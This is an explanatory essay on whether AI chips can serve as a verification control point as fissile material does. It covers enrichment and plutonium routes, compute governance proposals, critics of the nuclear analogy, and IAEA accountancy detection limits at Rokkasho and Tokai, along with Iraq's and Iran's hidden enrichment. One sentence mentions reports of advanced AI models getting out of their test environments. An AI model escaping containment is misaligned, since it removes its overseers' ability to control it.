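# Fissile material and AI chips as control points for verification

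## Why AI chips are compared with uranium

In arms control, verification means looking for evidence that a state has kept its promise not to build something. For nuclear weapons, the checking centres on fissile material, which can sustain a fast nuclear chain reaction. The main kinds are plutonium and uranium rich in the isotope U-235. Nobody can build a nuclear bomb without fissile material, only a few kinds of plant can make it, and inspectors can weigh and measure it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use through a system of inspections, measurements and reports known as safeguards.

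Many researchers, and some heads of AI companies, want verification for artificial intelligence similar to that for nuclear material. Software is easy to copy and hard to inspect, so their proposals focus on the specialised chips that train and run large AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can control AI more effectively through computing power, or compute, than through data or algorithms, and it draws the parallel with uranium. Writers in this field use "control point" or "chokepoint" to mean an input that a dangerous activity requires and that few actors can make or hold undetected. Plutonium fits that description well, but whether AI chips do is an empirical question.

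### What a bomb needs

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 or plutonium-239, the nucleus splits, releasing energy and one or more neutrons that can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of those neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything, and the reaction dies out. A bomb takes kilograms of metal rather than grams because a larger lump, or one that explosives have squeezed to a higher density, keeps enough neutrons inside for the reaction to grow rapidly.

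The amount of fissile material a bomb needs depends on its design. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives 8 kg of plutonium for a first-generation bomb and as little as 3.5 kg for an advanced programme, while IEER's *Fissile Material Basics* puts the usual range at 3 to 5 kg. Every nuclear-armed state keeps the exact minimum secret (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2005), so the IAEA uses its own round figures, called significant quantities, of 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium.

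Uranium is common, but only about 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235. Nearly all the rest is U-238, which is unsuitable for a bomb. Typical power reactors use uranium enriched to 3.5–5% U-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) contains at least 20%, and weapons typically use about 90%. The two isotopes are almost identical chemically, so enrichment plants must separate them by their slight difference in mass, usually by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* (2009) describes enrichment as the main barrier to producing uranium for weapons.

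Producing plutonium avoids the need to separate isotopes, but it requires both a reactor and a reprocessing plant. The reactor makes plutonium by bombarding uranium with neutrons, leaving it in spent fuel with intensely radioactive waste. The reprocessing plant then extracts the plutonium chemically. The chemistry is well established and easier than separating isotopes, but it requires heavy shielding and remote-handling equipment.

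Either route therefore requires a specialised industrial plant. Inspectors visit peaceful facilities because civilian and military plants overlap. Operators can, for example, reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make HEU. Feiveson, Glaser and colleagues, in *Fissile materials*, call access to the material the main technical barrier between a state and a nuclear weapon. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted 1,250 tonnes of HEU and 550 tonnes of separated plutonium in the world as of 2024, so the material is not scarce in absolute terms, but most states cannot make more of it quickly or quietly.

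### What a large AI model needs

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to calculate an output from an input. During training, the developer runs enormous amounts of text or images through the network, measures how far its outputs miss the target, adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program.

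Training an AI model takes a huge number of simple calculations. These are counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and the total measures the size of the training run. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2×10²⁵, ten thousand times more.

AI chips, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, are processors built to do this arithmetic in data centres. They made up under 1% of high-end chips produced in 2022, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's summary of work by Sastry and colleagues, which contrasts them with the graphics processor in a PlayStation 5. To train a large model, a developer connects thousands of AI chips with fast links into a cluster that works on one task. One cluster of 20,000 H100s that Amazon's cloud business had announced by early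 2024 would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

A chip has a speed, in operations per second, while a training run has a total. Many chips can reach that total quickly or fewer chips can reach it slowly. A cluster that performs 10²⁰ operations a second would need about twelve days at full speed to perform 10²⁶, and a cluster a tenth as fast would need nearly four months. (Both round numbers come from the reporting rules of a US executive order of 2023, since revoked.)

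Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to Sastry and colleagues, so someone who obtains a finished model can run it with a small fraction of the hardware used to train it. Inference still uses more chips overall than training does, because serving millions of users at once takes many copies.

The case for treating compute as the critical input rests on scaling laws, which describe how, for a given design, a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. The pattern is strong, and developers have invested large sums based on it. But it is observed in the performance of networks, whereas the amount of fissile material a bomb needs follows from nuclear physics. Sastry and colleagues themselves point out that scaling laws do not reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular skill.

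### Centrifuges, chips and the four properties

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare the production of enriched uranium with the production of AI models. Miners dig uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into low or highly enriched uranium. For AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are slow, difficult and expensive, both end in something with peaceful and harmful uses, and a regulator might monitor either.

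The comparison is inexact in one respect, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. During training, chips process data rather than being processed themselves, so an individual chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. On that reading, the counterpart of enriched uranium is the trained model. In Minval Politika's rendering of a *Foreign Affairs* essay (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, likewise describes the most powerful models as nuclear material that people could turn into weapons.

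Nuclear inspectors count the product, fissile material. An inspector would learn very little from counting trained models, because a model is a file and whoever holds it can copy it. The AI proposals therefore call for counting chips. From that count, an inspector can estimate how much training the owner could do in a month, but not how much the owner actually did. Nuclear analysts use a similar measure, breakout time, which is the minimum time a state would need to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. It depends mainly on the state's enrichment capacity.

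Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing hardware easier to control than AI models. One is that compute is detectable, because large-scale training needs tens of thousands of chips, a building that may cover several football fields, and large amounts of power and cooling. They add that an owner could put such a site underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run in it. Another is that compute is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by cutting the power, and a chip busy with one job cannot do another at the same time. Neither is true of a published algorithm. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

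Compute is also quantifiable, unlike the talent of a research team, because people can count chips and look up the speed and memory of each type. Its supply chain is concentrated, with TSMC making most of the world's advanced AI chips on lithography machines that only ASML can build. In the paper's scoring, compute rates high on all four properties, while a trained model rates low on detectability and quantifiability. These scores are expert judgements, and nobody has tested them against an owner who was trying to hide something.

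Of the four, quantifiability looks weaker in practice than in theory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on the figures developers report for their own training runs, with no independent technical means of checking them. The speed of an H100 is public, but an outsider would find it much harder to establish how many operations a particular hall of H100s performed over a given period, and for what purpose.

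### The cluster claim and the chip claim

The comparison with uranium covers two different claims, which are worth separating because evidence for one may not support the other.

The cluster claim is that nobody can hide a large cluster. Belfield relies on it when he argues that international oversight can concentrate on the five to ten biggest companies involved in frontier AI (the largest and most capable models of the day), because frontier AI depends on "huge, visible, expensive infrastructure". He projected that a training run in 2030 might use tens of millions of H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total processing speed) and 5 gigawatts of power, about the demand of a city of a million people. If he is right, inspectors need a list of the very large sites and some confidence that the list is complete, but they don't need to know where every chip is.

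The claim about AI chips is that governments can count and trace them wherever they are. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) make this part of a plan to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and small pariah states. They ask governments to know reliably where high-end AI chips are by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding location-reporting features to the chips. They openly model this on controls over fissile material. Belfield similarly wants a chip registry that records who holds each chip and where.

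The cluster claim resembles the search for undeclared enrichment plants, and the chip claim resembles plutonium accounting. Different developments would weaken each claim. Belfield acknowledges several that would undermine his scheme: scaling laws that stop holding, electricity that developers cannot concentrate in one place, much better algorithms, or advances in distributed training, which is training one model on chips at several sites linked by ordinary networks. Most of these would weaken the cluster claim by making the large building that reveals a cluster smaller or unnecessary. A good registry could still work despite some of them, since chips can be counted whether a site holds fifty or fifty thousand. It would fail if enough chips never entered it, through smuggling or through factories outside the system.

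How large is large enough? The IAEA can give an answer in kilograms. Nothing in physics supplies the matching number of chips.

### What researchers do with nuclear history

The comparison between AI chips and uranium is part of a wider practice of drawing lessons about AI from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that do this explicitly and sorts them by the problem they address.

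Some comparisons between AI and nuclear technology draw on the years around 1940, when physicists knew that a bomb was possible and argued over secrecy, and on the failed Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity. Others deal with rivalry between states. Many concern possible institutional models, above all the IAEA, though most writers who discuss these models stress that they would fit AI badly. The newest and most optimistic comparisons concern domestic safety rules like those for nuclear power stations.

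Hatz's main finding is that most of this work does not depend on AI and nuclear technology being alike. Some authors borrow nuclear concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, recast mutual assured destruction as "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a standoff in which states deter each other's most dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Others draw warnings from nuclear history. The Baruch Plan failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and rivals might see a scheme that froze one country's lead in AI the same way. Authors also cite the ambition of the 1940s to make bold proposals respectable again, such as an international monopoly over key resources.

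Hatz's sample may somewhat overstate support for the analogy. She excluded works that don't engage closely with a nuclear case or theory and works that make no recommendations for AI, which probably removed some sceptics. The distinction is still useful, because differences between the two technologies matter most when nuclear history is used as a model for controlling physical inputs. A warning can be instructive even where the technologies differ, but an inspection system built around a scarce material will work for chips only if chips share the features that make the material controllable. Hatz notes that Mauricio Baker thinks they may. In a 2023 study of nuclear arms control, he concluded that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verification in the successful nuclear cases if governments focus on chips and prepare the methods early.

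### The differences critics name

Criticism of the analogy has grown as it has spread. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical, sector-specific rules. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. Such critics cite mostly the same differences between the nuclear and AI cases.

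The most common objection to the comparison, for which Hatz cites *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) among others, is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put it more bluntly in a talk at Stanford, saying that a billion people have Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his family but recommends atomic bombs to nobody (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*). Amodei had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Most of those billion people must have gaming cards, which Sastry and colleagues would leave out of any controls, but Huang's point about ordinary use also holds for data-centre chips, which banks, hospitals and search engines run on.

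States designed the first nuclear weapons and have kept them under tight control since, but private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate, as the *Foreign Affairs* essay stresses.

Chips also give off no radiation. Customs officers can screen cargo for nuclear material with detectors, and IAEA inspectors can match the radiation from a sample to the precise properties of uranium or plutonium. Sastry and colleagues concede that neither technique works for chips. They also concede that knowing how to design a bomb has often not been enough to build one, because the builder still lacks the material, whereas published model weights let a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training.

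The last item on the list is the danger itself. Hiroshima showed what a nuclear weapon does, but experts still disagree about how dangerous AI is. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, even the recent reports of advanced models getting out of their test environments are too ambiguous, and too remote from most people's lives, to sustain political pressure for lasting oversight.

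## Counting plutonium at a declared plant

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and much of an inspector's work consists of checking those declarations. The core method is material accountancy, which Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, compare to an audit. The plant's operator keeps books on its plutonium and uranium, and inspectors compare the books with their own measurements. A chip registry would copy this part of nuclear verification, so it matters how accurate the original is. It works well for objects that inspectors can count and much less well for liquids and powders. (It can't find a plant that the state never declared, which is a separate problem.)

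### From the declaration to the closing balance

The state first describes the plant's layout, the material it will hold, and how that material will move through it. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022), the state must provide a preliminary description as soon as it decides to build. Inspectors later check the description against the building. The agency also uses the description to divide the plant into material balance areas, zones where whatever enters or leaves can be measured at the boundary.

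The operator then measures and records every transfer across those boundaries, and the state reports the figures to the IAEA. Inspectors repeat some of the measurements. They can count finished fuel assemblies, read the serial numbers and use a radiation detector to check that none is a dummy. A can of plutonium powder takes more work because they have to weigh it and then assay it, which means measuring how much of that weight is plutonium. Non-destructive assay does this from outside the can by measuring the radiation that comes through the wall. Destructive analysis, which uses up a small sample in a laboratory, is slower but usually more accurate.

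Inspectors use seals and cameras to monitor the plant between visits. If the seal on a tank is intact, they know that nobody has opened the tank since they last measured its contents. A camera above a spent-fuel pool records any movement of fuel.

At the end of the accounting period, conventionally a year, the operator cleans out the equipment as far as practicable and measures everything on hand. The books then close with a subtraction:

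MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero if every measurement were perfect and nothing had gone missing, but it almost never is at a plant that handles powders and solutions. Powder lodges in cracks and pores inside the equipment, scrap is hard to assay, and every instrument has some error. Theft would produce the same kind of discrepancy. The glossary's list of concealment methods includes overstating shipments, borrowing material from another site during inspections, replacing fuel with dummies, and "diversion into MUF", which means taking little enough for the loss to pass as ordinary measurement error.

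For accounting purposes, AI chips resemble fuel assemblies more than plutonium powder, because they are separate objects and don't leave residue in pipes as powder does. A chip inventory would therefore avoid the measurement error that causes most of the problems described below. It would still be vulnerable to false records, dummy chips and borrowed stock.

Inspectors and their instruments have to be at the plant to count its plutonium, because radiation from nuclear material can be detected only at short range, a distance people often overstate. Eight kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium emit about half a million neutrons a second, nearly all from the small share of the isotope plutonium-240. Their intensity falls with the square of the distance, so at about 20 metres they are roughly as frequent as the natural background of neutrons from cosmic rays, and at 100 metres they add only about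 4% to it, even without shielding. A large detector and a long measurement can extend the range to some tens of metres, but not to kilometres. HEU is harder to detect because it emits few neutrons, and a few millimetres of lead absorb most of its characteristic gamma radiation.

### How much and how soon

The IAEA uses the significant quantity (SQ) to decide how large a loss it must be able to detect. The SQ is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg for U-235 in HEU, and 75 kg for U-235 in less enriched uranium, which a state would have to enrich further. All three values allow for material lost in making bomb parts. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that people often mistake the SQ for the minimum amount a bomb needs.

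Critics think the IAEA's significant quantities (SQs) are too high. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005) repeats a proposal by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, to cut the SQs for plutonium and HEU about eightfold, which would put plutonium at 1 kg. By the group's own estimates, 1 kg is enough only for a highly skilled builder making a one-kiloton bomb. A 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, would take a skilled builder 3 kg and an unskilled one 6 kg. Halving the SQ therefore looks easier to defend than dividing it by eight.

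Even halving the 8 kg significant quantity (SQ) would be expensive. Inspectors must visit often enough that nobody can remove an SQ between visits, so Moore estimates that a 4 kg value would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is chronically short of money, so any change becomes a political dispute among its member states. The 8 kg figure has a basis in weapons physics, but it has lasted partly because a lower one would cost more.

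The IAEA derives its timing goals from conversion time, its estimate of how long a state would need to turn diverted material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The agency assumes that the state already has the workshops, has practised with substitute materials, and has built and tested the rest of the weapon.

| Material diverted | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU metal | 7–10 days | One month |
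| Plutonium or HEU in unirradiated compounds, fuel mixtures or scrap | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or HEU in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium below 20% U-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Seven to ten days seems a fair estimate of the shortest time a state would need to turn material into bomb parts, since by Cochran's reconstruction Los Alamos had nine days at most to make the last uranium parts for the Hiroshima bomb. But he finds it puzzling that the agency allows itself a month to detect the loss of material that a state could convert in about a week. Even a month would leave too little time for the agency to report to its board, the board to report to the UN Security Council, and diplomacy to have any effect.

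The one-month goal is still in use. In a letter of 30 July 2025, the IAEA reminded the Iranian government of the goal and told it that verification of its HEU was overdue (IAEA, 2025). But Roberts (2012), in *How Well Will the IAEA Be Able To Safeguard More Nuclear Materials*, found that the agency had rarely met such goals for most of its history and lacked the staff and money to inspect much more. A longer delay may be acceptable in a state where the agency has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

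The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), a Washington research group, goes further, arguing in *Make US-Japanese Nuclear Cooperation Stable Again* that no inspection system can give enough warning once a country has a stock of separated plutonium. The table supports this for a government that has prepared everything in secret and is willing to be caught. Safeguards can still deter a government that wants to keep its work secret, because it cannot be sure of escaping detection before its bomb is ready. The IAEA counts deterrence among its aims but admits that it can't really measure it.

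### A 1% error at a large plant

Measurement error matters most at plants that handle a lot of plutonium in liquid form. The standard example is Rokkasho, a reprocessing plant in northern Japan. *Designing and Operating for Safeguards* (Johnson and Ehinger, 2010) calls its safeguards the most challenging the IAEA had faced. As of 2014, Rokkasho was due to start commercial operation in 2016. It missed that date, so the figures here describe the plant as designed.

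Rokkasho can process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, or 8,000 kg, which is 1,000 significant quantities (SQs). Kuperman and colleagues report that the IAEA expected a measurement uncertainty of about 1% in a reprocessing plant's material balance, and that this figure did not improve between 1990 and 2001. One per cent of 8,000 kg is 80 kg, or ten SQs.

The smallest loss that inspectors can reliably detect is larger still. Suppose that nobody has taken anything. The MUF will still vary from year to year around zero, with a standard deviation of 80 kg. The agency's advisers recommend a false-alarm rate below 5%. To hold false alarms to 5%, inspectors must set the alarm 1.65 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. Now suppose that someone removes exactly 132 kg. The measured MUF will vary around 132 kg and fall below the alarm level half the time, so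 inspectors would miss the theft in one year out of two. To catch it 95% of the time, the loss must lie a further 1.65 standard deviations above the alarm level. That makes 3.3 standard deviations in all, or 264 kg of plutonium. (Kuperman and colleagues print 246 kg for a plant of this size, but the multiplication gives 264.)

The annual books can reliably reveal a loss only if it is at least 33 significant quantities (SQs) of 8 kg each. With the Department of Energy's value of 4 kg, the same amount would be 66. The books are almost useless for detecting the loss of a single SQ, which moves the material unaccounted for (MUF) by a tenth of a standard deviation and raises the chance of an alarm from 5% to about 6%.

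Better instruments lower the detection limit only in proportion to the reduction in measurement error. Kuperman and colleagues cite Shirley Johnson, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards project at Rokkasho, who acknowledged in 2006 that even an uncertainty of 0.7–0.8% would leave the limit far above the goal of one SQ. The formula gives 185–211 kg for that range. The plant's size matters more here than the precision of the measurements. A pilot plant with a tenth of the throughput and the same 1% error would have a detection limit of about 26 kg. Cochran likewise estimates that a state with a large declared plant could take one SQ in about a month without being detected, while a state with a pilot plant would need a year.

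### More frequent balances, seals and cameras

Inspectors can detect smaller losses if the plant balances its plutonium accounts more often. If Rokkasho ran evenly and drew up a balance every month, about 670 kg would pass through in each period. A 1% error would be under 7 kg, and the detection limit would fall to about 22 kg. With weekly balances, the limit would fall to roughly 5 kg, which is less than one SQ. The real limits would be higher, because these figures leave out the error in measuring what is inside the pipes and tanks on balance day, which doesn't shrink as the period gets shorter.

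Marvin Miller of MIT proposed weekly balances in 1990, under the name near-real-time accountancy. But Kuperman and colleagues explain that a full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so doing one every week would leave no time to operate the plant. Operators must instead use non-destructive assay to estimate what is in the equipment while it runs. One such system at Rokkasho has an uncertainty of 6% even on fairly pure mixtures of plutonium and uranium. With 130 kg of plutonium in process, that is about one SQ.

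Slow theft is also hard to detect. A thief who took 150 grams a week would have one SQ in a year, and no single weekly balance would reveal the loss. Inspectors would have to notice a small drift over many weeks, and an instrument with a slight but constant bias produces the same kind of drift.

An accidental leak at the THORP reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England provided the best test of frequent accounting. In 2001 the plant's operator, British Nuclear Fuels, and inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear authority, declared in a joint paper that near-real-time accountancy was fully operational there. A feed pipe later began to leak. By the time staff found the leak in 2005, about 83 cubic metres of solution had collected on the floor outside the pipework, containing about 190 kg of plutonium, or nearly 24 SQs. The plutonium never left the building, and the company's accountants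 were the first to notice a problem, at a time when several leak detectors were out of order. But the accounts took about eight months to reveal the loss, which the rules required inspectors to detect within one month.

Seals and cameras partly compensate for measurement error because they don't depend on weighing anything. A thief who could hide 8 kg of plutonium in the measurement error would still have to get it out of a sealed tank or past a camera. But a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for inspectors to watch them all, so Kuperman and colleagues treat surveillance as a useful supplement to accountancy, not a replacement for it.

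### The discrepancies at Tokai

Japan cooperates closely with the IAEA, yet its plants at Tokai have had large discrepancies for years at a time. Kuperman and colleagues describe three of them.

The first arose at a plant that made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, workers noticed plutonium sticking inside the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled it. The operator, PNC, and Los Alamos developed a way to measure this residue in place, with an overall uncertainty of about 15%. By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. Fifteen per cent of that is about 10 kg, so even if all of it was stuck in the equipment, inspectors could not exclude the loss of one SQ. The IAEA asked PNC to cut open the gloveboxes and measure the plutonium directly. PNC refused, and the dispute continued until an American campaign group, the Nuclear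 Control Institute, made it public in 1994. PNC then shut the plant, spent $100 million on removing and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the MUF was below 10 kg.

Tokai also held between 100 and 150 kg of plutonium in scrap left over from decades of fuel work, according to press reports from the mid-1990s. Much of it was so impure that the available instrument measured it with an error of 10–50%. Even a 10% error on 150 kg is 15 kg, which means inspectors would have had a 95% chance of noticing a loss only if more than six SQs had been taken. In 1998 the IAEA announced that PNC would spend five years converting the scrap into a form that laboratories could measure properly.

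The largest discrepancy came from Tokai's older reprocessing plant, which had operated since 1977. In January 2003 Japan admitted that the plant had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the incoming spent fuel was supposed to contain, a gap of about 25 SQs and nearly 3% of everything it had processed. A few months later the government revised the gap to 59 kg, saying that 106 kg was in liquid waste, 12 kg was in the metal tubes that had held the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. Kuperman and colleagues doubt that anyone could know these amounts so exactly, since plutonium in waste is among the hardest to measure. The original 206 kg figure was also uncertain, because it relied on an estimate of how much plutonium the fuel contained on arrival.

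Nobody has produced evidence that Japan diverted any of this material, and the IAEA has never accused it of trying. Most of the deficit in the fuel plant's books disappeared once PNC cleaned the equipment, which strongly suggests that the missing plutonium had been there all along. But establishing this took more than two years after the dispute became public, even though Japan wanted to be believed. Similarly, the operator of a closed fuel plant at Cadarache, France, expected to find about 8 kg of plutonium in its gloveboxes, but the clean-up crew soon collected 22 kg and the authorities projected a total of 39 kg.

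### How the IAEA answers the criticism

Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and one of Kuperman's co-authors, is among the most persistent critics of accountancy at large plants. He and the IAEA roughly agree on the arithmetic. The agency has acknowledged that it can't achieve a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of one SQ at such plants, and it adopted a looser target based on what instruments could measure. Kuperman and colleagues see this as lowering the standard until the existing system could pass.

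The IAEA argues that it doesn't rely on accountancy alone. Johnson argued in 2009 that the ten-SQ uncertainty at Rokkasho was the reason for additional measures, many of which inspectors could carry out on short-notice random visits. The IAEA also now plans its work for each state as a whole, as its report *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) explains. Analysts list the routes by which a state could obtain material for a bomb and estimate how long each would take. They set higher detection goals for the short routes and for those that involve separated plutonium, HEU, enrichment or reprocessing. A state that took plutonium from Rokkasho would also need somewhere to turn it into metal, and inspectors might find that place too.

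This is a reasonable answer, but it relies on finding secret plants, which is harder than checking declared ones. When the IAEA concludes that a state has no undeclared activities, it may reduce inspections at some of that state's declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes the agency can find every secret plant in the country and that nobody can send the material abroad for processing. They support unpredictable visits and the search for hidden plants, but don't think these justify checking declared plants less. By mid-2025 the agency had applied its revised planning method to 45 states, and in almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

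The critics' evidence also deserves some caution, because much of this literature comes from one circle that is sceptical of plutonium fuel. NPEC funded a research assistant for Kuperman's paper, commissioned Roberts's and co-hosted the conference where Cochran presented his. However, the central numbers in this literature come from operators and the IAEA's own staff.

### Workload and budget

Roberts found that the number of significant quantities (SQs) of nuclear material under safeguards grew fivefold between 1987 and 2010, while the days inspectors spent on inspections hardly changed. In 2010, inspectors carried out 1,750 inspections, 423 checks of plant designs and 142 visits under the wider access rights that some states grant.

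El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Arabic news report on the IAEA's annual safeguards statement, gives nearly 3,000 field verifications at more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations in 2025. The IAEA's own figures for 2024 were over 3,000 verifications at over 1,300 sites, so inspectors had more places to cover but carried out no more verifications. They rely on equipment for much of the routine work. In 2025 the agency maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, verified more than 24,000 seals and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

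The IAEA reached conclusions for 179 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, El Balad reports. For 75 states, it found that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could conclude this only about the material the state had declared.

Funding for safeguards has not kept up with the workload. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets aside €171.4 million a year for nuclear verification, 39% of the IAEA's operational budget. That has to cover the search for undeclared plants as well as the work at declared ones. The agency had asked for its overall budget to keep pace with inflation, but member states held it at the 2025 level in cash terms. According to the same document, the amount of material and the number of facilities under safeguards are at a record high, and the agency expects both to grow rapidly.

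## Finding enrichment plants that were never declared: Iraq and Iran

Material accountancy can check only what a state has declared. *The IAEA’s Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty’s Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the first safeguards rules, which the agency's board approved in 1961. They required inspectors to confirm that particular reactors and batches of fuel stayed in peaceful use. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later extended safeguards to all the nuclear material in a state, but inspectors still spent nearly all their time at declared sites.

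The scarcity of fissile material does not solve the problem of finding undeclared enrichment plants, because neither a plant nor the HEU it makes gives off a signal that inspectors can detect from far away. Iraq hid an enrichment programme for about nine years, and Iran built two enrichment plants before it told the IAEA about them.

### Iraq's second programme

In the 1980s, inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year. They checked the fuel for its research reactors, which included HEU from France and the Soviet Union, and found it all there. Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium in buildings at the same centre that the inspectors did not visit. The scientists had started in about 1982, the year after Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha. The government later built a production plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and began a second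 at Ash Sharqat.

Iraq relied mainly on calutrons, machines that fire a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field. The lighter U-235 atoms curve more tightly than the U-238 atoms and land in a separate collector. The United States used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb but abandoned them soon after the war because they are slow and use enormous amounts of electricity. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive them.

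Iraq's programme employed thousands of people in large buildings with heavy power supplies, but foreign intelligence agencies missed most of it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, and inspectors later identified more than twenty.

They could do so only because Iraq had lost the war. In April 1991 the UN Security Council made Iraq accept inspections anywhere in the country as a condition of the ceasefire. An Iraqi defector then described the calutrons to American officials. On 28 June, inspectors acting on US intelligence reached a military site near Falluja and photographed lorries driving away with calutron parts, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme on 7 July.

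Iraq's calutrons had produced only small amounts of low-enriched uranium by then, but after invading Kuwait in 1990, the government planned to build a bomb faster by taking uranium from a safeguarded reactor. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), it dropped the plan only because coalition bombing accidentally destroyed other equipment it needed. Inspectors would have noticed the missing fuel at their next visit, which could have been months away.

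### Wider access and new kinds of evidence

The discovery in Iraq led to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary supplement to a state's safeguards agreement that the IAEA introduced in 1997. A state that adopts it must report much more than its stocks of nuclear material, including its uranium mines, nuclear research and the workshops where it makes centrifuge parts. Inspectors can ask to visit these places at 24 hours' notice. Baker explains that the notice for some inspections at declared plants falls from 24 hours to two.

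The agency already had the right to demand a special inspection of an undeclared site, but in practice it needed credible evidence of a violation first. In 1993 it demanded to see two suspected waste sites in North Korea, which refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The IAEA has seldom used this power, and Baker notes that it did not use it in Syria even after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there. The Additional Protocol makes a visit easier to request because the agency can ask for one to resolve a question, without accusing anyone of cheating.

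The Additional Protocol's main weakness is that states can decline to join it or, as Iran did, stop applying it. By 2021, 137 states had a protocol in force, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Syria did not.

In the 1990s the agency also began collecting environmental samples. Inspectors wipe walls, floors and equipment with cotton cloths. Laboratories search the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across and measure the mix of isotopes in individual particles. If a government says a plant has never enriched uranium above 5%, even one particle enriched to 60% gives inspectors serious reason to question that claim.

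These particles are hard to clean up. In 2003, inspectors asked to take samples at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran. Iran refused for several months and renovated the building in the meantime. The samples still contained enriched uranium, and Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there with uranium gas. However, a particle does not show who made it. Iran blamed other HEU particles found in the country on imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and the IAEA later judged that this explained most of them.

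Swipe sampling works best when inspectors know which building to enter. The Additional Protocol also provides for sampling air, soil and water over a wide area, but the agency's board must first approve the procedures and has not done so. Centrifuges are hard to detect this way because the gas inside them is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak draws air in instead of releasing uranium.

Satellite pictures cover a wider area. According to Baker, the agency began to use them only in the 1990s, after it failed to find undeclared plants. Analysts look for buildings with the right size, location and security for an enrichment plant, and for signs of heat, such as a roof where snow does not settle. These signs are suggestive at best, because many ordinary factories are also large, warm and fenced.

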